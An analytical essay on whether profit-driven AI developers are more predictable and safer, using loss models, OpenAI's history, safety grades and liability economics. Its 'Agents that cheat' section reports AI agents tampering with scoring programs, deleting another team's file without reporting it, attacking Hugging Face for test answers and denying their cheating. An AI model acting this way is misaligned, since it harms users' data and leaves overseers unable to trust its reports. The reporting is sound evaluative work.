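Knowledge is valuable when someone can act on it. Suppose an urn holds 70 red balls and 30 blue ones. A player who knows that red is more common can bet on red and win 70% of the time, while a player who doesn't know which colour is more common will win only half the time. The case for predictable developers depends on regulators, like the first player, knowing what to expect and being able to act on it.

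### A worked example

Let *b* stand for how far a developer leans towards danger, and *s* for the strength of the safeguard a regulator sets beforehand, measured on the same scale. The loss to society is (*b* − *s*)², so doubling the gap between them quadruples the loss. The regulator chooses *s* knowing the average of *b* and how widely it varies, but not its actual value.

Developer P wants profit, and its lean has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Developer Q, which has some other motive, is much less dangerous on average, with a mean of 1, but harder to predict, with a standard deviation of 2. For either developer, the expected loss is (mean − *s*)² plus the square of the standard deviation.

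| Developer | Expected loss with no regulator (*s* = 0) | Expected loss with *s* set at the developer's mean |
|---|---|---|
| P (mean 3, standard deviation 1) | 9 + 1 = 10 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Q (mean 1, standard deviation 2) | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0 + 4 = 4 |

P is twice as bad as Q without a regulator but four times better with a competent one. A competent regulator can foresee most of P's danger and choose a safeguard that cancels it. Most of Q's danger comes from its spread, which no safeguard chosen in advance can remove.

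The regulator doesn't have to be perfect. If it manages a quarter of the right safeguard for each developer, P is worse, at about 6.1 against 4.6, but if it manages half, P is better, at 3.25 against 4.25. The two are equal at about 39%. Different numbers would move the break-even point, and if P's average were bad enough, the regulator would have to be nearly perfect. So predictability makes up for a worse average only if someone uses it well enough.

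The model also counts excess caution as a loss. If Q turns out to need no safeguard, the regulator's safeguard of 1 still does some harm, as an unnecessary delay to a useful medicine would. That is reasonable, but the formula treats a safeguard that is too strong by 2 as exactly as bad as one that is too weak by 2, which is hard to defend for a technology that might kill people on a huge scale.

Counting only the shortfalls doesn't change the ranking. If each developer's lean follows a bell curve, the expected losses become about 10 for P and 4.2 for Q with no regulator, and about 0.5 for P and 2 for Q with *s* set at each developer's mean. But if excess caution had no downside, the regulator could impose an enormous safeguard on both developers and stop worrying about either. Predictability is valuable partly because safeguards have downsides, and a good forecast lets the regulator avoid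 imposing more than it needs.

The example is also too favorable to P because it assumes that P's lean stays the same whatever the regulator does. A real company facing a costly safeguard can lobby against it or look for a loophole, and a company that cares mainly about money will usually do so if that is cheaper than complying. The regulator could allow for some of this in advance, but not if the lobbying determines who the regulator is.

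The assumption that the regulator must choose *s* before it learns what the developer is like also favours P. If the regulator could watch the developer and adjust the safeguard before any harm occurred, Q's unpredictability would matter much less. Many ordinary industries are regulated this way, with inspectors finding a problem and ordering the firm to fix it. The assumption may be more realistic for AGI, since a model could do irreversible damage before anyone understood what had gone wrong.

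### When one reckless developer is enough

In the worked example, P's predictability makes up for its worse average only if somebody regulates. But predictability can also make up for a worse average without a regulator, if only extreme behaviour causes a catastrophe. Suppose nobody regulates, leans follow a bell curve, and a catastrophe happens whenever a developer's lean exceeds 6. P's lean exceeds 6 about once in 740 tries, and Q's about once in 160. So Q is more likely to cause a catastrophe, even though it is much safer on average.

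The risks add up across developers. Ten independent developers like P would have about a 1.3% chance of producing at least one catastrophe, compared with about 6% for ten like Q. The argument from extremes is that variety among developers raises the total risk if a single reckless one can cause a catastrophe for everyone. Nine careful developers cannot make up for a reckless tenth, because any developer can release a dangerous model alone and none can make the whole industry pause.

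The result depends on how extreme a developer has to be before it causes disaster. If a lean of 4 were enough, each P would have a 16% chance of causing a catastrophe and each Q about 7%. Uniformity protects people when typical behaviour is comfortably safe, but when it is already close to disastrous, variety at least offers some chance that one developer will behave better and perhaps find a safer method that others copy.

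Investors also may not reduce variety in the right way. The Financial Times columnist expected them to push out executives who are too cautious. That would make companies more alike by removing the most careful ones. The typical company would become more dangerous, and the most reckless would be no safer than before.

The variety of developers is a separate problem from their number. In Wioletta Dziuda's model of an AGI race, described by the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety as more firms enter. This happens even if no firm is unusually greedy or strange. Replacing a mixed group of ten developers with ten profit-seekers might reduce the variety, but the race would be just as crowded. If the prospect of profit attracted ten more, the race would become more dangerous even if all twenty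 companies were easy to predict.

### If nobody can build it safely

All of this assumes that some developer could build AGI safely if it wanted to. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, deny this for superintelligence. The central claim of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as Lawfare quotes it, applies to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet". In a supplement to the book, *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they write that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. If they are right, no safeguard would be enough for P or Q, and it would hardly matter which of them built the superintelligence.

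Yudkowsky and Soares add that even if a safe method existed, the companies would probably bungle it, because cutting corners is often a competitive advantage. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and flaws in Boeing's 737 MAX led to two crashes that killed 346 people, yet both are still giants. This second argument is compatible with the view that motive matters, since it suggests that commercial pressure makes things worse. A defender of profit-seekers would have to answer it with evidence about how well regulation works.

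The claim that no one can build superintelligence safely is much more contested than the claim that doing so would be hard. Even someone who gives Yudkowsky and Soares a 60% chance of being right should still care who builds it, because a better developer could help in the other 40% of cases. Motive also matters for AI systems short of superintelligence, which a criminal could misuse or a government could use to entrench itself.

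Another reply accepts their claim in full. If nobody can build superintelligence safely, the safest developer is the one most willing to stop, and that willingness depends heavily on motive. A profit-seeker might accept a ban that also bound its rivals, because it would not lose customers to them by stopping. Its investors would lose the profits they had hoped for, but a government could compensate them or make the work too expensive to continue. Financial incentives would have little effect on someone who thinks building superintelligence is worth human extinction. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be "so bad" if humans were not the final form of intelligent life.

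Most developers are not like that, and *Making Sense of the Death Race* explains their behaviour mainly by optimism and by getting used to danger. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, had every selfish reason to be careful, yet one of his engines killed him in 1930. So we can't assume that self-interested developers will stop when their own lives are at stake. They have to believe in the danger first, and both greedy and idealistic people can persuade themselves that everything will be fine.

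An idealist who believes in the danger may be more willing to stop than any company. But Yudkowsky and Soares think that the people who understood the threat never started AI companies, so the founders are mostly people who had talked themselves out of believing in it. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* views the founders more kindly, as believers who started their labs to prevent extinction when AGI was a taboo subject and there were better ways to make money. The commenter inferred that if these labs closed, fewer new ones would replace them than people feared.

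That may have been true in the 2010s, when people who wanted only money had little interest in AGI and so posed little danger. Now that AI companies earn billions, it is much less plausible. If the believers stopped today, profit-seekers would want to win their customers and hire their staff, so an agreement to stop would have to bind the profit-seekers too.

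## How predictable AI companies have been

The "better the devil you know" argument starts from the claim that profit-seeking developers are easier for outsiders to predict than other developers. Hindsight makes this claim look stronger than it is, because almost any decision can seem profitable afterwards. For example, people can explain either delaying a product or rushing it out as profit-seeking, since a delay might protect the company's reputation and a rush might win customers. A fair test must use forecasts that someone could have made beforehand. OpenAI is the best company to start with, because it began as a charity and brought in investors in stages.

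### OpenAI from charity to company

OpenAI's founders and other backers pledged $1 billion to the nonprofit in December 2015, but by 2021 it had received only about $133 million. Research was getting expensive. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, a quarter of its budget, while the total spending of Google's lab DeepMind was $442 million. Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018.

In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, and left the nonprofit in control of it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they invested, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. An investment would have to grow by 58% a year to reach that limit in ten years, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world, as its leaders hoped AGI would make it.

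Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, another $2 billion by 2022, and in January 2023 promised $10 billion more. It had no seat on the board, and OpenAI's rules barred most of the nonprofit's directors from owning any of the company.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying it "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI". Senior colleagues had complained about his honesty and his handling of safety. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The employees also had money at stake. They had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company would have been worth far less without its chief executive or most of its staff. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him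 left the board.

Someone who considered only financial incentives would not have foreseen Altman's dismissal, since the directors gained nothing from it, but could have guessed how it would end. This is decent support for the argument, because the people with a financial stake behaved more predictably than those without one. But many employees may have liked Altman or distrusted a board that explained itself so badly, and nobody knows how many would have signed if they had owned no shares.

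In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to remove the cap on returns and end the nonprofit's control of the company. Its leaders argued that they could not otherwise raise enough money, and part of a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank soon depended on a restructuring. Former employees and other critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and the new structure took effect on 28 October with the approval of both attorneys general.

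OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns just as the cap was starting to matter. Microsoft's 27% stake was worth $135 billion, which implied a value of $500 billion for the company, about 34 times its value in 2021. Investors from 2019 had presumably done even better.

New investors have since diluted the older ones. By late 2026 the OpenAI Foundation owned 22.5%, Microsoft 23.3%, and employees and other investors 54.2%, though the Foundation still appoints the board. Dilution has not made the Foundation poorer. According to EconoTimes, its shares were worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, excluding its rights to more. At the $852 billion valuation in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, its smaller percentage would be worth about $190 billion. Altman has postponed the stock market listing until 2027.

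Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the nonprofit's purpose and enriching themselves. He wanted the court to undo the restructuring and direct $150 billion to a charitable trust (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, an advisory jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed his claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its promise.

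SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. He is right that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise. But the deadline for suing was three years, so the jurors presumably thought he had reason to sue by about 2021. If so, a well-informed outsider could see where OpenAI was heading long before it removed its profit cap.

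### Do only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

After Altman's return, some advocates of AI safety decided that they had been wrong to see the labs as anything but ordinary corporations. They argued in 2024 that a lab has to build some of the best models to influence AGI, and that only giant technology companies and a few large investors can pay to train them. These funders can take their money elsewhere. Microsoft could hardly justify spending billions of its shareholders' dollars on a model that the developer might withhold for altruistic reasons. They concluded that even the most safety-minded lab has to act as if it cared only about profit, because a more obedient lab will take its place if it refuses.

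The argument led to predictions specific enough to check.

| Prediction in 2024 | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labs will evade or abandon structures that limit profit | OpenAI removed its cap on returns, but its nonprofit still appoints the board. Anthropic kept its trust when it listed |
| Labs will discard voluntary safety commitments once they become inconvenient | Four leading labs weakened or cancelled promises to pause |
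| OpenAI may go public and shed the rest of its safety structure | OpenAI filed for a listing, then postponed it. The structure remains |
| Funders will keep a tight grip on the labs | Microsoft lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, and Anthropic's new shareholders got very little say |

The predictions about the labs were more accurate than the prediction about their funders. High training costs give investors decisive influence over a lab only while it has few investors to choose from. In November 2023 OpenAI depended on Microsoft for both money and computers, so Microsoft had a lot of influence. Later, many investors were competing to fund the same few labs, so each had less leverage.

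OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company, contrary to the prediction. This still modestly supports the "better the devil you know" argument, because OpenAI's leaders wanted to end that control, as one would expect of people seeking investment, and two state officials had enough power over the company to stop them.

### Promises to pause

The best evidence for the 2024 argument is companies' promises to stop training or releasing models if their safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic announced in September 2023 that its Responsible Scaling Policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 ruled out releasing a model that still posed a "high" risk after safeguards, or further developing one that still posed a "critical" risk. In May 2024 Google DeepMind wrote that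 if a model reached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready, it would "put on hold further deployment or development" or take other precautions.

All three later loosened these promises, and rivals were an important reason. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added that whether it adopts its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". In April 2025 OpenAI warned that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause when it released version 3.0 of its policy.

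The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, reports that Meta has also weakened or cancelled a pledge to pause. The reviewers want Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back". They note that between 2024 and 2026 the same four companies dropped their bans on military use of their models and began seeking defence work, although Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

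Anyone who assumed in 2023 that the labs would put profit first could have predicted that their promises to pause would not last, since a company that pauses alone loses customers to its rivals. But a lab that cared only about safety could also have loosened its promise, reasoning that pausing alone would give the lead to a more careless developer. The forecast is useful because it doesn't require knowing which motive was at work.

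The timing was much harder to predict. Google DeepMind's original wording lasted about nine months, OpenAI's sixteen and Anthropic's twenty-nine. All three faced similar competition for customers, so a regulator who had used the profit motive to predict when the promises would weaken could have been off by more than a year and a half.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything lasting in its place. People had warned that this would happen, but their forecast restrained no one, and few of them had the power to act on it.

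### What following the money missed

Founders have the decisive votes at most frontier labs. Their investors may well be right that the founders will make them rich, but once they have bought shares, they can do little except sell them. Anyone forecasting a lab's behaviour therefore has to ask what its founder wants, a question the profit motive was supposed to make unnecessary.

The scale of spending would also have surprised someone who expected ordinary commercial caution. OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and was earning at a rate of $12 billion a year by July 2025. That October it agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, equal to more than twenty years of revenue at the July rate. It lost an estimated $9 billion that year. By 2026 its annual revenue had reached about $50 billion, which makes the purchase look less extreme. A profit-seeker would have signed the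 deal only if it expected such growth, so knowing that OpenAI wanted money would not have been enough to predict that it would sign.

Executives also asked for limits on their own industry. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with calling for global institutions that could slow AI development when needed. David Krueger, a University of Montreal professor who helped grade the companies, welcomed similar "gestures" from chief executives. But he complained that they still weren't telling people how urgent the risk is.

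People who view the labs as profit-maximisers can explain this, because a company may want rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. They had already acknowledged in 2024 that companies would try to shape any rules they couldn't prevent. But if both fighting regulation and asking for it count as profit-seeking, almost nothing a company does about regulation could prove the theory wrong. It would be more informative to predict which rules a particular company will support, and what it will do when a rule it supports in public starts to cost it money. The cynics have some evidence on this. The Index's reviewers found that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI (the SpaceX business that makes Grok), leaders' reassuring public messages did not match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

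### Why the prospect of AGI makes forecasting harder

Like AI companies, oil companies spend heavily on uncertain rewards, but outsiders can look at what earlier wells produced. Nobody has sold AGI, and both its value to whoever builds it and the best way to build it are guesses.

Suppose two executives care only about money and think AGI would be worth $10 trillion to their company. Each percentage point added to the chance of building it is then worth $100 billion, twice OpenAI's annual revenue. One executive thinks an extra round of safety tests would raise the chance by a point, because an accident could lead the government to shut the company down. That executive should be willing to lose up to $100 billion in sales to run the tests. The other thinks the tests would lower the chance by a point, because a rival might build AGI first, and so should skip them even if they would bring in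 $90 billion of extra business.

The two executives have the same motive and their estimates differ by only two percentage points, yet they would make opposite decisions, with enormous consequences. Outsiders can't see these estimates, and the executives have no track record with AGI that could be used to correct them.

How much a company can justify spending on AGI also depends on when its executives expect AGI to arrive. If a company discounts future money at 10% a year, $10 trillion is worth about $6.2 trillion today if it arrives in five years, but only about $1.5 trillion if it arrives in twenty. So an executive who expects AGI in five years can justify spending about four times as much as one who is equally motivated by profit but expects it in twenty.

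It is also unclear whether profits from AGI would be worth having. OpenAI warned investors in its capped-profit company to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. If AGI made almost everything cheap, a fortune might buy little that other people lacked. A government might also tax most of it away, if it could still enforce taxes on the company that controlled AGI.

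In such a world, a share in the company might be valuable mainly for the control it gave. A founder who had started out wanting money would then have a reason to want power, and the older argument for trusting greed depended on those two desires being separate.

Still, most decisions at AI companies do not depend on what happens after AGI. Employees can sell shares long before then, and rent on data centres is due every month. The profit motive is therefore a reasonable guide to next year's prices and products, but a much worse guide to whether a company will start a training run that might produce AGI, and that decision matters far more for safety.

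Anthropic's share offering shows how much of an AI company's value depends on guesses about future growth. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The Associated Press reported that this raised about $81 billion, the most in any initial public offering. The shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, or about 26 years of sales at its third-quarter rate.

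According to Fortune, the price fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December it was about 45% above that level. Anthropic's prospects can hardly have changed that much in two weeks. If investors who all want to make money are this unsure what the company is worth, they are unlikely to agree on what level of caution would increase its value.

### Safety scores among companies that all want revenue

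In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave nine AI companies very different grades for how careful they are. Seven reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, using evidence from before 3 June. All nine companies want revenue, so the spread in grades suggests that the profit motive doesn't determine how careful a company is.

| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score (A = 4.0) | Answered the institute's survey |
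|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

The companies differed most in how they govern themselves, where Anthropic got a B and four companies failed. They were most predictable on existential safety, meaning their plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival. Their grades there were more alike and also their worst, with six of the nine failing and none getting more than a D+.

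Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework, while the reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Both companies wanted revenue throughout, and each remained under its founder's control, so neither the profit motive nor founder control can explain why Meta improved and xAI got worse.

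But the grades are an imperfect measure of safety. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and several reviewers share its concerns. The grades also depend largely on what companies publish or tell the institute, so a careful but secretive company would do badly. The four companies that didn't answer the survey got the four lowest scores. Not answering probably isn't the only reason, since Z.ai answered and scored only 0.01 more than Alibaba, which didn't. Careless companies may also be less likely to answer surveys about safety.

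Mistral, a French company, told Axios that the Index penalises developers who release their models for anyone to modify, and whose customers can add the safety controls they need. This could explain part of Mistral's score. The reviewers attributed Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own choices. The three highest scorers are among the richest developers, which can more easily afford large safety teams.

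Even with these problems, the gap between a C+ and an F is too wide to dismiss. It suggests that knowing only that a company wants money is very little help in predicting how careful it is. It doesn't refute the claim that profit-seekers are more predictable than idealists, because idealistic labs might vary even more, and no frontier lab relies on donations, so the two groups can't be compared.

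A regulator would also know each company's past grades. These were a fairly good guide to its next grade, at least at the top, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places in both editions. Past grades would work just as well for predicting the behavior of an idealistic lab with a long enough record.

### Agents that cheat

Tests of the models themselves rely less on what companies choose to publish. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent that had to free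 up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian article about the launch, gives the results for Claude, Grok and the worst of the Gemini models.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
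|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceX | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Grok 4.7 cheated more than sixty times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, although both developers sell their models to paying customers. But the cheating rates of Google DeepMind's best and worst models differ by about 55 percentage points, more than the 50 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7, and the company's motive can't explain a difference between two of its own models.

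The table is not a reliable ranking of how much each company cares about honesty, because other factors could explain the differences. The models vary in age, size and price, and a more capable agent may cheat less because it can do the task properly. Developers may also have trained some models on similar tests.

Results can also look much worse on a different test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five frontier models on hacking tasks and caught all five cheating, and that most would not admit it when asked. That same summer, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a hacking test. Only months later, a newer OpenAI model had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's results. To find out whether an agent would cheat, a regulator would have to test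 that particular model on the kind of work it was going to do.

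## When profit rewards safety and when it rewards risk

AI companies all want revenue but differ widely in how careful they are, and much depends on whether safety is profitable. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) write that customers, liability law and regulation usually make it so. The three, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, thought these pressures were weaker in AI than in most industries.

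### How safety can pay

A business that lets an AI agent manage its files will lose money if the agent deletes them, so it has good reason to choose a model that rarely does, if it can tell which model that is. Consumers can't judge the safety of a plane's software, and Askell and colleagues expected buyers of AI to have the same difficulty. Public tests help buyers compare models, at least on the failures testers think to look for.

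Customers also have little reason to pay to protect other people. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. A faulty brake can kill a pedestrian as well as the driver who bought the car, and a chatbot that helps a criminal mostly hurts people who never used it. Microsoft asked governments to regulate facial recognition partly because a company that pays to prevent misuse may never earn the money back.

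*Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* suggests that AI safety could develop as cybersecurity did. When breaches became expensive, companies started paying firms like CrowdStrike to prevent them. But a company that buys protection from hackers is mostly protecting itself, so the comparison works for AI failures that hurt the customer and much less well for those that hurt other people. The essay quotes a critic, Kat Woods, who similarly objects that customers usually want to improve their own lives and don't much care whether a purchase improves the world.

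Investors may push for safety if they fear fines or lawsuits, but they have other worries too. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024) reports that Microsoft's shares fell by about 5%, or $140 billion, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and reached a record high when he returned. Investors evidently worried more about losing a successful chief executive than about whatever had worried the board.

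Researchers can refuse to work for a careless lab, which hurts it most when it needs them to build its products. Roughly half of OpenAI's safety researchers left in 2024, complaining that safety had become less of a priority, but OpenAI kept growing. A lab can also pay unhappy people to stay. In 2017 DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google because they worried about what it would do with their inventions. Google raised their pay and stock awards, and Lovely reports that they "stayed put".

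Insurers could apply steadier pressure. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect a company's precautions and charge higher premiums if they are poor. A careless company would then pay more every year, even if no disaster happened.

### Grok and Character.AI

The essay's main evidence is a set of cases in which, it says, companies acted only after harm had become expensive. In December 2025, xAI gave all Grok users tools for making and editing images, and many used them to digitally undress real people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. When journalists asked about this, xAI at first sent only an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

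According to the essay, xAI restricted the tools after California's attorney general opened an investigation. News reports support most of this. California announced its investigation on 14 January 2026, and late that day xAI said it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. But xAI had already limited the image tools to paying customers the week before, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

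By then Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and Britain and the European Union were investigating, according to the Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026). Legal pressure probably mattered, but it came from several governments at once, along with a great deal of public anger. It may not have been enough, since two days after California opened its investigation, the state's attorney general demanded that the company stop the images immediately, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026).

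Virginia and Oregon sued Musk companies in November 2026. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes Virginia's claim that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", because xAI had removed standard protections to win users for a "lagging product". Virginia also alleges that charging for the image tools merely made the abuse profitable. xAI had said the charge would make abusers easier to hold accountable. Both could be true, since a credit card payment earns money and also identifies the user. The company, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok.

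Virginia also argues that most major developers had designed their products from the start to prevent such images. If so, the essay is wrong to suggest that companies invest in safety only after something has gone wrong. Grok's rivals wanted money too, but they had more users and a reputation to protect. A company that is behind has less to lose, and it can attract attention by offering what its competitors refuse to. Knowing how well a profit-seeking company's business is doing therefore helps predict how careful it will be.

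The penalties may be too small to change this. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, so even 100,000 violations would cost $250 million, or about 0.014% of the $1.8 trillion valuation at which SpaceX expected to list. It also wants the companies to give up any "ill-gotten gains". Giving up those gains would not deter companies by itself, because a company that loses only its profit when punished, and sometimes escapes punishment, still comes out ahead.

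Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, 14, died by suicide after months of talking to one. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, the company announced it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, connects the decision to legal and regulatory pressure, and Fortune (2026) mentions an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission.

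A year later Character.AI was bankrupt. The lawsuits over the deaths of minors were probably not the only cause, since the company also had serious trouble earning revenue (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Its product still had more than 20 million monthly users (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Forty attorneys general asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). Anyone harmed by a bankrupt company has to compete with its other creditors for whatever is left.

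These companies were reacting to the threat of losing in court. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, found that by late October 2026 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Such cases are hard to prove. When the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company replied that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use.

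Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, thinks such lawsuits could eventually transform the industry. But tobacco companies faced decades of lawsuits because their products kept killing people a few at a time. Lawsuits work best on harms that happen often and leave the company and the courts intact, whereas an AGI disaster might happen only once.

### Why a company buys too little safety

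Even if victims were certain to win in court, the threat of a lawsuit would not fully deter a company that couldn't pay for all the harm it caused. Lawyers call such defendants judgment-proof. In the standard analysis, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell pointed out that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of damage exactly like one that does $30,000, because either would take everything they own.

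For an AI company, let *x* be how much care it takes, *c*(*x*) the cost of that care, *p*(*x*) the chance of a disaster, *H* the harm a disaster would do and *A* the company's assets. A company that wants only money will choose *x* to minimise

*c*(*x*) + *p*(*x*) × min(*H*, *A*)

where min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Society needs the company to minimise *c*(*x*) + *p*(*x*) × *H*. If the company could pay for all the harm, the two formulas would be the same, and a perfectly greedy company would take exactly the right amount of care.

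Suppose a $20 billion safeguard would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. Society would gain 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, which is five times what the safeguard costs. A company worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, would gain only 1% of that, or $17.5 billion. It would lose $2.5 billion by buying the safeguard, so it would decline.

| Value of the company | What the safeguard is worth to its owners | Do they buy it for $20 billion? |
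|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (a start-up) | $0.1 billion | No |
| $852 billion (OpenAI's 2026 valuation) | $8.5 billion | No |
| $1.75 trillion (Anthropic on 19 November) | $17.5 billion | No |
| $2.2 trillion (Anthropic on 4 December) | $22 billion | Yes |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | Yes |

The danger is the same in every row. Anthropic's owners would have refused the safeguard on the day of the listing and bought it two weeks later, only because the share price had risen. The start-up would pay at most a thousandth of what the safeguard is worth to society. So if people must rely on greed to make AGI safe, they should prefer very rich companies, though these are also harder for a government to control.

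Using market value for *A* is generous. It makes sense if a disaster would make the company's shares worthless, but most of that value rests on guesses about future profits, which victims could not collect. Anthropic had $131 billion before its listing, which raised about $81 billion more. The total of about $212 billion would cover about 2% of a $10 trillion claim. If the company had an even chance of escaping blame and surviving, the safeguard would be worth half as much to its owners.

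Low assets also lead companies to take on projects they should not. Shavell's example was an electricity company worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions in damage. Suppose an AI company expects to earn $60 billion from a new model and skips the safeguard. Its owners face an expected loss of 2% of $1.75 trillion, or $35 billion, so they go ahead. But the expected harm to society is $200 billion, and even with the safeguard, the expected harm plus the safeguard's cost would be $120 billion. Nobody should build the model unless it would also bring other people very large benefits.

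The problem is smaller if courts hold a company liable only when it has been careless. In the example, the company would then buy the safeguard, because spending $20 billion would avoid an expected loss of $35 billion. But a court would have to know which safeguards a careful company would have bought. And if a disaster would drive away all the company's customers whatever the court decided, its owners would be no better off for having been careful.

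Insurance can help, though companies won't always want it. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 accident, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would never have had to bear. Shavell showed that someone who cares only about average gains and losses will therefore buy none. If a government makes them buy full cover and the insurer can see how careful they are, the insurer will charge more for carelessness, and they will take the right amount of care. If the insurer can't see this, an accident would cost them nothing extra, and in Shavell's model they take no care at all.

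An insurer might find it easier to check whether an AI company owns a safety device than how well it trains its staff or how honestly it reports worrying test results. Askell and colleagues also noted that some AI disasters could be too large for any insurer to cover. Shavell (2005) cautions more generally that many, but not all, of these results about individuals should carry over to firms.

### Would the owners' fear of death be enough?

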